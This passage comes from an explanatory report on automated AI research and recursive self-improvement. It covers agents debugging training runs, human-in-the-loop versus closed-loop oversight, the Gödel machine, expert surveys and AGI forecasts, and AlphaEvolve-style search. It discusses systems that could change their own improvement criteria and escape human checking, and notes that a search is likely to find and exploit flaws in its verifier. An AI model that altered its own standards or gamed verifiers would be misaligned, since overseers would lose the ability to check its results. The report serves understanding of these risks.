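# Using AI systems to build better AI systems: whether it works, whether it compounds, and what it means for controlling AI progress

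## What it means for AI to build AI

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development: writing code, running experiments, analysing results and choosing what to try next. The leading AI companies already work this way in part. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, reported in its November 2026 *Technical primer* that these companies' AI systems write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

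Engineers can give an AI system the abilities it lacks in two ways. They can add them one at a time, for example by collecting examples of tax law, writing a tool for reading spreadsheets, or designing a training exercise for long conversations. Or they can build a system that does this engineering and let it supply the missing abilities, including some that nobody had thought to list. The first approach gives results early, but the work grows with the number of abilities needed. The second may take years and produce little, but if it succeeds, the same work helps with every later improvement. Companies pursue both at once, because a model that is good at programming can be sold as a product and also used to help build the next model.

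Taken to its end, the second route leads to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which an AI system develops a better successor, which is in turn better at developing the next one. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic says that it has not reached this point and that the outcome is not inevitable.

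### The steps of making a frontier model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are mostly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text by predicting the next word or part of a word. An agent is a model running in a loop. It observes something (a file, an error message), takes an action such as running a command, observes the result, and continues until it reaches a stopping condition. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, classes a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when it answers once and stops. The harness is the program that supplies the loop, tools, memory and standing instructions.

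Work on a new model starts with deciding what to try. A researcher might suspect that a different mix of training text would help with mathematics, or that a change to the network's design would save computation, and a manager decides which ideas get staff and chips. AI agents contribute least at this stage. In some projects they propose and test ideas, but high-level planning accounts for only a minimal fraction of what agents write, according to the breakdown of agent use in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

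Most ideas fail and full training runs are expensive, so researchers test ideas on small models first. The number of tests is limited by compute, the computing power available, which depends on how many specialised chips a company has and for how long. A person used to write the experiment's code, launch it, monitor it and plot the results. An agent can now do all of that once somebody has specified the experiment, and Anthropic reports that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at this work. Anthropic also reports that Claude still has large gaps in its judgment about which goals to choose.

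The next step is preparing the training data. Raw web pages, books and code contain duplicates, spam and broken text. People decide what to throw out and in what proportions to mix the rest, agents write and run the filtering programs, and models generate some of the training material.

In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. A frontier run occupies a large cluster of chips for weeks or months. People approve the run and decide whether to stop it, while agents increasingly monitor it and repair faults. Anthropic reports that a routine upgrade in its training systems began crashing tens of thousands of jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text. Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed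 a fix in about two hours. The company estimates that the same job would take a person two to three days. Anthropic chose which case to publish, but such work seems to be common. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

Pretraining produces a model that predicts text well, and post-training turns it into a good assistant. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of tasks with correct responses. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training program strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026. People decide what the model should be good at and what to reward, and agents can do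 much of the rest. Chen and colleagues describe a system that ran the entire post-training of a mid-sized model over several weeks without human intervention, though people had set its objective.

Developers then have to test what the model can do. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, lets them compare models. In SWE-bench, for instance, a model gets a real codebase and a real bug report and has to write a change that passes the project's own tests. Agents run such evaluations and trace the causes of odd results. People still decide which scores to believe, whether the benchmark measures anything the company cares about, and whether to release the model. Once the model is deployed to users, agents help keep the service running.

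A single model can help with several of these steps in its own development. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* reports that the team used early versions of the coding model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose its test results.

The sequence above simplifies the work. The research group Epoch AI considered sorting research tasks by training stage but decided against it, because a task such as writing experiment code occurs at every stage and real training has many more than two phases. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) instead lists more than sixty tasks under six headings (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks under close direction; at 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request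 while a person supervises. The ratings are the group's subjective judgments. The list splits a task wherever AI might plausibly take over two halves of it at very different times. This division is useful because a statement such as "AI does most of our research" means little unless one knows which tasks the speaker counted. Epoch AI also concedes that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, and a list of human tasks would miss these.

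### What improves, and who checks it

"Self-improving AI" covers several different things, and much of the confusion about it comes from treating them as one. An agent that fixes software bugs, for example, can improve an answer by running tests on its draft and correcting what fails, but that gain disappears when the session ends. It can also improve its harness, by adding a better search tool or saving a note on how to handle a certain kind of error, and the next session benefits even though the model hasn't changed. A developer, or the agent itself, can collect its successful fixes and train the model on them, which changes the weights and so affects every product built on that model. Or the agent can improve the research process, for example by finding a training method that lets models learn more from the same data, which developers can use for every later model.

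As AI moves from improving a single answer to improving the research process, the gains last longer and spread further, but they also become harder to check. A test suite shows within minutes whether a bug is gone, while the value of a new training method may not be clear until someone has used a lot of compute on a larger model.

Chen and colleagues divide the field slightly differently. They group answers and harness together as behaviour in deployment (393 of their papers), and treat changes to the weights through training (340) and automated research (139) as separate categories. Their remaining technical category (318) is the evaluator, which is whatever judges the quality of an attempt, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a human rater. Evaluators deserve their own category because an agent can only be "better" by some evaluator's standard, and an agent that improves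 against a bad standard gets better at the wrong thing. An evaluator that works automatically, such as a test suite or a timing measurement, is called a verifier.

They also distinguish systems by who validates each change. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change, as when a programmer reads an AI-written edit before accepting it. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal determines which changes are kept, and people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. Nearly all the work in the survey has a human on the loop. But the survey covers published research, most of it from 2026, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can see industrial practice only through what companies choose to publish. The most advanced loops are probably the least visible to them.

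Whether humans are in the loop means little without knowing what the system can change, and vice versa. A program that revises its own prose overnight with nobody watching is a closed loop, but it is harmless. Much more is at stake when a company's agents design the next model's training, even if people approve every step. Readers who see a system described as running "with no human in the loop" should therefore ask what it was able to change.

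The sources also disagree on what "recursive self-improvement" means. For AISI, it often means the full automation of AI research, with no human intervention needed. In their survey, Chen and colleagues call recursive self-improvement open-ended only if the system also modifies the criteria or machinery of improvement. They call improvement against a fixed external standard "bounded self-refinement". A laboratory that ran without people but pursued a fixed set of benchmarks would therefore count as recursive self-improvement under AISI's definition and as bounded self-refinement under the survey's. AISI's definition is more useful for judging the speed of progress, because removing people removes the delays they cause. The survey's distinction matters a good deal for control, because people can check the results against the standard as long as the system can't change it.

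### Why AI-assisted coding is not enough

A company whose AI writes nearly all its code may still have no recursive loop. A loop also requires that the AI's changes carry over to the next system and help build the one after that. An AI-written billing page doesn't meet the first condition because it doesn't change any future model. A model that learns to write better French verse may pass that skill on, but the skill doesn't help train its successor.

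Suppose a company needs twelve months to produce a new model, and a coding assistant cuts that to six. If the assistant doesn't improve, every later model also takes six months, so the company's speed doubles only once. For the gain to compound, the new model has to be better at building models than the assistant was, so that the next one takes five months, or four. Whether improvements continue at that rate in practice is an empirical question.

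Today's practice falls between the two cases. GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug its own training, and because it is a coding model, a better version would presumably be better at debugging the next training run. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes each generation of systems at the leading companies as contributing to the next. Systems therefore inherit some useful improvements from their predecessors, while people do everything the agents cannot. But the human-designed procedure for improving a system rarely changes. In a review of 45 self-improving systems, *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that 69% improve against a closed target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key, and that the program doing the improving is almost always fixed.

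### From the ultraintelligent machine to the benchmark

In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said he expected that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. He imagined them sharpening their wits by talking to one another. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, considered what would happen if machines could also design machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could in turn design even better ones. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, a term that now usually means an acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. His argument does not address how hard each further improvement would be to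 find.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing from 2001 on, gave the name "seed AI" to a system built for this purpose. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes seed AI by the fact that its changes expand its capacity to improve, not just its performance at some task. This is the second of the two conditions above.

The strictest version came from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, set out in full mathematical form, may rewrite any part of its own program, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. Its starting program has two parts. One deals with the outside world, and may be quite mediocre. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, what the designers know of the environment, and the goal. A typical goal is the expected sum of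 future rewards:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, including its program, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and the sum runs from the present moment $t$ to the end of the machine's life at $T$. $E_\mu$ is the average over the ways the environment might behave. The searcher generates candidate rewrites, each paired with an attempted proof, until it finds a proof that switching to the new program now gives a higher $u$ than keeping the old one. Then the machine switches. The new program may include a new proof searcher, so the machine can also improve the way it finds improvements.

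A machine left unchanged would keep searching and might find a better rewrite later, and $u$ already includes the value of that possibility. A proof that switching now is better therefore also shows that waiting for a better rewrite is not worth it. This is why Schmidhuber could call the rewrites globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Some improvements cannot be proved even in principle, since any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931. Many more would take too much time or memory to prove. For present-day AI, this second problem is overwhelming. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool ought to help, but whether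 it does depends on the task and on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. No one can write down axioms for a large language model that would allow a proof either way.

Zhang and colleagues kept the self-modification but replaced the proof with a test. Their agent edits its own code, and the new version is scored on a coding benchmark. The next version inherits the edit because the edit is part of its code. They acknowledge assuming that the edit also helps with further edits. Their reasoning is that modifying an agent is itself a coding task, so an agent with a higher coding score should be better at it. The model's weights and the procedure for selecting which agents produce new versions stay fixed throughout.

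Testing can accept changes that no one could have proved useful, but it can also accept mistakes. Luck can inflate a score on a sample of tasks, and the score covers only what those tasks measure. A good score also lacks Schmidhuber's guarantee that a longer search would not find a better rewrite. Zhang and colleagues address this last problem by keeping an archive of earlier working agents, including mediocre ones, so that the search can branch from one of them when the current best stops leading to improvements.

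## The argument that automating AI research is the decisive step

A company that builds an automated AI researcher first, and leaves it to fill in whatever other abilities AI lacks, is betting on an argument with four premises:

1. AI research happens on computers, and a program can often check the results, so AI systems can take over this work before they take over most other work.
2. Automated researchers could then supply the abilities that AI systems still lack.
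3. The gains feed back into the research strongly enough to speed progress up.
4. How companies run this one process therefore largely determines how fast AI capabilities grow.

A critic can accept the early steps of this argument and reject any later one. They might agree that AI systems will soon run their own research but doubt that the resulting systems would know how to manage a hospital. Or they might accept both claims but expect each round of improvement to be smaller than the last.

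Two exercises in 2025 collected the views of people close to the work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former research scientists at a frontier company (xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic), nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The sample was far from random. The team invited 182 people, found ten of the 25 through contacts and recommendations, and picked the rest because they had published or presented related work. One author developed the themes alone, and Claude, which is made by Anthropic, sorted the answers for the charts. The counts give a decent idea of which arguments are in circulation, but they are unreliable for estimating how many researchers believe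 them.

The other exercise was CSET's closed workshop, held over a day and a half in July 2025 with people from frontier companies, government, academia and civil society. CSET published its findings in January 2026. Both exercises predate most of the 2026 evidence, so some participants may have changed their minds.

### Why AI research might come before other work

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made this argument in *Automating AI Research* in May 2026. He put the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he described this as a system that people could tell to make a better version of itself, and that would then do so on its own.

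AI systems are software, and Clark regards most progress in AI as unglamorous engineering. Researchers take a system that works, enlarge part of it, fix what breaks and enlarge it again. Ideas that change the field, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, are rare. An AI system that couldn't come up with such ideas could still improve itself, but more slowly.

Clark supports this with benchmark results. On SWE-bench, the test of real bug reports, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On CORE-Bench, where an agent has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Scores are lower on tasks that look more like a whole job. PostTrainBench asks agents to post-train small open models, and in April 2026 the top systems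 scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions the developers' own staff trained. Clark concludes that AI can already automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but leaves open how much of the research it can do.

*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, bases the case for near-term automation on four assumptions. The first is that AI research consists of tasks such as optimising software, designing experiments and building interfaces. The second is that most of this work reduces to software engineering, and the third is that models are approaching high levels of human competence. The fourth is that company staff are serious about their plans and truthful about how much of their code AI writes. Outsiders can debate the first three, but they mostly have to take the fourth on trust because, as CSET complains, nearly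 all the information comes from patchy and voluntary company releases.

Most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected the same path, with 17 describing AI that gets very good at coding and then, gradually, at AI research itself. But 15 also distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder. Two thought the difficulty lay in validation, because a model can produce any number of ideas but somebody still has to tell the good ones from the bad. A PhD student added that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. Experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out those few, the student said, and models tend to learn what is typical in their data rather than what is exceptional. Evidence on how well AI systems do at this kind of judgment, or research taste, has grown a good deal since those interviews.

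The strongest objection disputes the claim that a program can often check the results. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended tasks. They point out that most evaluations of progress towards recursive self-improvement use easily verifiable tasks. When they gave frontier agents open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Clark acknowledges that every benchmark has its own flaws and asks readers to look at the overall trend. Combining benchmarks helps if their flaws differ, but not if nearly all of them share the flaw of using only tasks that a program can mark.

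*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) gives a reason why such a gap would open. Much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software marks the model's answers right or wrong. This training makes a model better at problems whose answers software can check, but it doesn't necessarily make the model better at choosing which problem to work on.

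How much this weakens the argument depends on how much automation the argument requires. AI research includes a lot of work with easily measured results, such as a faster training program or a lower error rate, and probably more of it than law or management does. That is enough for AI to take over a large share of the research early, but not enough to show that the research could continue without people.

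### Whether a good AI researcher can supply everything else

CSET's participants disagreed about how useful an AI system that could automate AI research would be outside an AI company. Some found it self-evident that such a system would have broad abilities and succeed at many other things. Others thought research skill alone would fall well short, and that experience of the rest of the world matters more.

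The sceptics' argument starts from what CSET calls last-mile data, the large volume of data from a particular real-world job that a model may need to do that job well. Frontier companies have excellent data on their own work, because they record every experiment, code change and failed run. They have nothing comparable on how a ward sister runs a shift or how a factory manager deals with a late supplier. A company could therefore automate its research completely and still lack the data to make the resulting system useful elsewhere. A scientist at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that the companies have far less expertise in every field other than AI, and so have good reason to trade with the rest of the world instead of trying to automate it themselves.

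Two properties determine how serious the problem is. One is sample efficiency, the amount of data a system needs to learn a new task. A person can become useful in a new job after a few weeks of watching and trying. If AI systems could learn from as little experience, the lack of stored data would hardly matter. The other is the need for serial experimentation, in which the result of each trial guides the design of the next. In many fields even the best experts can't find the answer by reasoning alone, and adding more of them doesn't remove the wait for results, such as the time a chemical reaction takes to finish. Simulation and automated laboratories can shorten the wait in some fields, but nobody yet knows how many.

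The natural reply is that automated researchers could work on sample efficiency itself, and human apprentices prove that learning from little data is possible. Automated research can also supply some of the missing practice. One company employee at the workshop had used internal AI tools to build around a thousand training environments for future models, far more than one person could have made alone. This reply answers the problem of learning from data well, but it helps less when nobody has collected the data. Hyperdimensional says, for example, that recording enough human perception might make it possible to train robots for all physical labour, but that AI researchers can't automate the recording.

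Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that most of the disagreement about superintelligence is about the step from superhuman AI research to AI far more capable than people at everything. People with long timelines often grant that AI will become superhuman at AI research but dispute that superhuman ability across the board would follow. Evidence that AI research is speeding up doesn't help resolve that dispute. CSET proposes measurements that would, such as whether sample efficiency improves as research becomes more automated. If it doesn't, large effects outside the companies would lag behind automation inside them, which would leave governments some time to respond.

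### Whether the gains feed back

To understand why its participants kept talking past one another, CSET identified four scenarios for how automation might go. In the explosive scenario, AI first makes research perhaps 20% more productive, then takes over a growing share of the work until research is ten, then a hundred, then a thousand times as productive, and human involvement falls towards zero. In the "fizzle", AI also takes over more and more of the work, but the research yields too little for the effort and computing power put in, and capabilities level off early. The third scenario is named after Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the parts of a job that can't be sped up limit how much faster the whole job can get. AI writes the code and runs the experiments, but people still have to devise research programmes or operate data centres, so progress stays at a manageable pace.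 In the "expanding pie", people keep discovering that further progress needs some new contribution that AI can't yet make.

The expanding pie is the easiest of these to overlook, because accounts of an intelligence explosion usually pair fast progress with the disappearance of human researchers. In the expanding pie, a company's research may go very fast while people remain central to it.

An example in Hyperdimensional shows how wide the range of possible gains is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that human-led research makes each unit of computing power go about four times as far every year. Suppose AI multiplies the number of researchers by ten. If discoveries grew in proportion, the yearly gain would be fortyfold. If people had already been finding most of what was practical, it might be eightfold, or 4.8-fold. If there were nothing more to find, the companies would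 get the same improvements a bit sooner. The automated researchers are equally good in all of these cases. The cases differ in how much remains to be found and how hard it is to find, which the growth models are meant to estimate from data.

Salvaggio raises a different doubt, about what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Something has to produce the signal a model learns from and change that signal when it stops being useful, and at present people do much of this. If the "self" is only the model, it isn't improving itself, because something outside it decides what counts as better. The improvement is real if the "self" also includes the graders, the task list and the staff who revise both, but then it isn't the machine's own. Salvaggio also expects a sealed loop to deteriorate. The agents in a swarm are copies of one model, so they tend to choose similar tasks and approaches, and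 their output returns as input, like the feedback when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker.

The microphone analogy fits some loops better than others. Timing a piece of code brings in new information from outside the model on every run, however alike the agents are. Sameness is a greater danger when agents choose what to study, because there is no comparable measurement for that choice. Designers can also counteract sameness. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps an archive of older agents for its search. So the question about the "self" doesn't rule out a feedback loop, though it does identify choosing what to study as the part companies would have to automate last.

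Field and colleagues found that only two of their 25 participants clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but 16 transcripts contained doubts about an explosive version. Eleven participants named computing power as a limit and five named data. One scientist at a frontier company objected to the idea that it would be like somebody flipping a switch one day, and expected a gradual change that people could watch as it happened.

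### How much depends on this one process

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 transcripts, was that it makes every other risk worse. One interviewee called it a superset of the other worries. Seventeen feared that institutions and human understanding would fall behind. The figure of twenty is less impressive than it looks because Field and colleagues defined the technology loosely, as AI able to contribute meaningfully to developing frontier models, and by that standard it arguably exists already.

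Secrecy adds to the worry, because a process that determines the pace of AI is harder to govern if outsiders can't see it. The study's figures on whether to expect secrecy don't quite match. The abstract says that 17 of 25 participants expected companies increasingly to reserve such systems for internal use, but in the detailed results, half of the 20 who gave clear answers expected this and a fifth expected public release. Participants who expected secrecy cited competitive advantage and scarce computing power, while those who didn't said that a company needing another $20 billion from investors each year has to show revenue.

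Kapoor and colleagues object to the argument for a different reason. They regard AI as a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think slow human and organisational change, rather than capabilities, sets the pace at which society changes. The position grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which Narayanan and Kapoor counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

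In medicine, for example, some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, while others dismiss the idea because clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years, but go on to ask which parts of drug testing computers could simulate and which rules would have to change. They also observe that some of the AI industry's fiercest critics share its belief that capabilities decide everything, and so put most of their effort into slowing capabilities down.

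These points contradict the inference, which people often make without noticing, that fast growth in capabilities will quickly transform everything else. They don't contradict the claim that automated research determines how fast *capabilities* grow. Kapoor and colleagues still take recursive self-improvement seriously. Their model of AI progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of an explosion, and they want to test the claims about recursive self-improvement so that they get early warning if their own model is wrong. They founded STABL, a research organisation, partly for this purpose.

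There are also reasons to doubt the narrower claim about capabilities. Computing power keeps growing independently of automated research, and Hyperdimensional expected the new data centres of 2026 to speed up progress just as automated research arrived, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Tadepalli points to Google DeepMind, which caught up with its rivals' public models in the autumn of 2026 after many observers had written it off. If better internal AI decided the race, a company with weaker internal AI should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind may still trail in the models it doesn't release. For 2026, "largely determines" seems too strong. The claim would be much more plausible if AI systems did nearly all the research, since a change in how a company ran them would then affect nearly all of its progress.

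### Why new evidence may not settle it

The clearest split in the interviews was between researchers at companies and those at universities. Current researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through incremental improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would need conceptual breakthroughs. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, given enough computing power.

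Each side has an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that their leaders encourage discussion of the subject, and that they had watched one confident objection after another turn out to be false. Academics said that their culture rewards criticism, that they remember decades of broken promises in AI, and that anyone who talks about intelligence explosions risks looking like a crank. Believers also tend to leave universities for the companies, which widens the gap even if nobody changes their mind. The companies answer to investors, who like to hear about rapid progress. Company researchers have better information because they are closer to the work, but they have worse incentives, and it is hard to tell from outside which matters more.

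CSET doubts that time will settle the disagreement, because both sides hold assumptions that let them explain contrary evidence away. At the time of the workshop, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People expecting slow progress saw this as a lack of general intelligence, while people expecting fast progress blamed poor software tools and thought performance would jump once the tools improved. Evidence that AI is taking over a growing share of research tasks is also open to both interpretations. An optimist expects the automated share to speed up the automation of the remainder. A sceptic replies that the tasks automated first are the ones that are easy to specify and score, so rapid progress through them only means that automation will stall sooner. Until progress stalls, observers can't tell whether there is no barrier or one that hasn't been reached yet.

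Evidence from the autumn of 2026 offered a rough test of this prediction. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The report changed people's views, but mostly about AI research itself. One group of forecasters moved its predicted dates much earlier. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed the findings but came to think people were changing their views too quickly, because the report covers AI research and not the step from there to everything else.

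Some forecasters have said in advance what would count against their forecasts. Clark writes that if no AI system can train its own successor by the end of 2028, that will have revealed a fundamental deficiency in the current approach, and people will have to invent a way past it.

### What the forecasts are forecasts of

A predicted or claimed date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is of little use without a definition of the term. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. Also in 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI, by which he meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, in two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind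 Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

More careful forecasts exist. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, is a revision by several of the people who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes Legg's scale of AGI levels, and Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reports his latest estimate, of 25 November. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, from 20 April to 11 May, of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

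| Forecaster | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | A frontier model can train its own successor autonomously | 30% for 2027; about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | *Superhuman AI Researcher*: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much |
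| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*: AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | *Minimal AGI*: an agent can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform | 65% before 2028 (provisional) |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | *AGI*: most of the panel agrees that a system on the market outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median 2050 |

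Clark's milestone doesn't depend on how the automated researcher compares with people. A model that trained a slightly better successor, slowly and at great expense, would meet it, even though a company might still prefer its human staff. The Superhuman AI Researcher has to be better than human researchers. Legg's minimal AGI is defined by ordinary mental work rather than research. Most people can't train a frontier model, so an agent could match them at ordinary mental work without being able to train one, and a superb AI researcher might fail at some ordinary tasks. Legg expected full AGI, which includes achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after the minimal kind.

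The panel's event is the most demanding. A system that beat every expert but stayed inside one company wouldn't count, nor would one that cost ten times as much as a person. The 2050 date applies only if the event happens this century. An 80% chance that it does, with half of that falling by 2050, means about a 40% chance by 2050, though this is rough because the two figures are medians of separate answers. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median date of 2047.

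Differing definitions explain only part of the gap. The panel and *AI 2027* also disagree about what will happen. If AI that beat top experts at virtually everything arrived in 2027, an affordable commercial version would hardly take another two decades.

Neither has a fully reliable record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier survey by the institute, in which the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after that survey closed in December 2025. In the spring survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability would be one that takes a human 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey ended.

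The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have moved both later and earlier. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the scenario (2025), 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, and their medians were somewhat later. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an easier milestone, AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines than before. Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest of the three, then gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, all three thought it likely in 2027.

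METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest single reason for the change. From it, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had given that level less than a 4% chance for that month. They also tried several simpler extrapolations, most of which pointed to the second half of 2027 or to mid-2028. They couldn't establish why their model had been so far off, and said they had published quickly because of the urgency and might have made modelling errors. Their forecast therefore depends heavily on whether METR measured Anthropic's acceleration correctly and on how much of it came from AI.

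## How AI systems improve code, agents and models today

Most published systems that improve code, agents or models use a version of the same search method. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it, a language model proposes changes, and the system keeps the changes that raise the score. The search can change a piece of code, an agent's harness or a model's weights, and which of these it changes affects whether one gain makes the next easier to find.

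### The search, step by step

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a typical version, a coding agent built at Google DeepMind. With small variations, the steps are these:

1. Keep an archive of candidate programs and their scores. Storage costs almost nothing. The archive loses its value if it fills up with near-copies of one program, so AlphaEvolve's designers built theirs to preserve variety as well as high scores.
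2. Pick a candidate to change. This is cheap too, but a search that always picks the highest scorer can spend its whole budget polishing one mediocre idea, and one that picks at random wastes effort on bad programs.
3. Ask a language model for a change. The prompt contains the chosen program, some earlier ones and their scores, and the model replies with the lines to replace. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of such replies for a problem, while its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions. If the prompt includes the whole history, it eventually outgrows the amount of text the model can read.
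4. Run the changed program. This takes seconds for some mathematical problems and hours if the program trains a model, and it often costs far more than proposing the change. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 hours of computing per candidate feasible. Some programs crash, and slow ones hold up the search because the next round has to wait for their results. AlphaEvolve therefore tries each candidate on small, easy tests first.
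5. Score the result with a verifier. Somebody has to write the verifier, and a search that tries thousands of changes is likely to find any flaw in it.
6. Keep the candidate or discard it. The decision is free, but a program with a lucky score can displace a better one, and later changes then build on the wrong program. Repeating the measurement reduces this risk and multiplies the cost of running candidates.
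7. Repeat until the money or time runs out. The search may stall long before that, and a stall doesn't reveal whether a better program exists.

The scoring step takes up much of the human effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would steer it towards valid solutions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes similar work at Google, where researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The search closed about half the gap in test error between a simple probe and the best achievable one. The researchers first ran a small search, tested the results on data the search hadn't used, and debugged why they scored lower than they had in the search. They then ran a larger search,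 which created new computing bottlenecks to debug.

A researcher interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026) said that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. The researcher added that the improvement loop may stop after the first round if the AI can't judge the quality of its own output.

### Better code from a fixed model

AlphaEvolve's most direct contribution to AI development is to kernels, the small programs that carry out a single operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on an AI chip. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the company's announcement of the system, AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel in the Gemini models by 23%, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. The second figure is so much smaller because training involves a great deal besides that kernel. If the kernel accounts for a share $s$ of the training time and becomes $k$ times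 as fast, then

$$\frac{T_{\text{new}}}{T_{\text{old}}} = 1 - s + \frac{s}{k}$$

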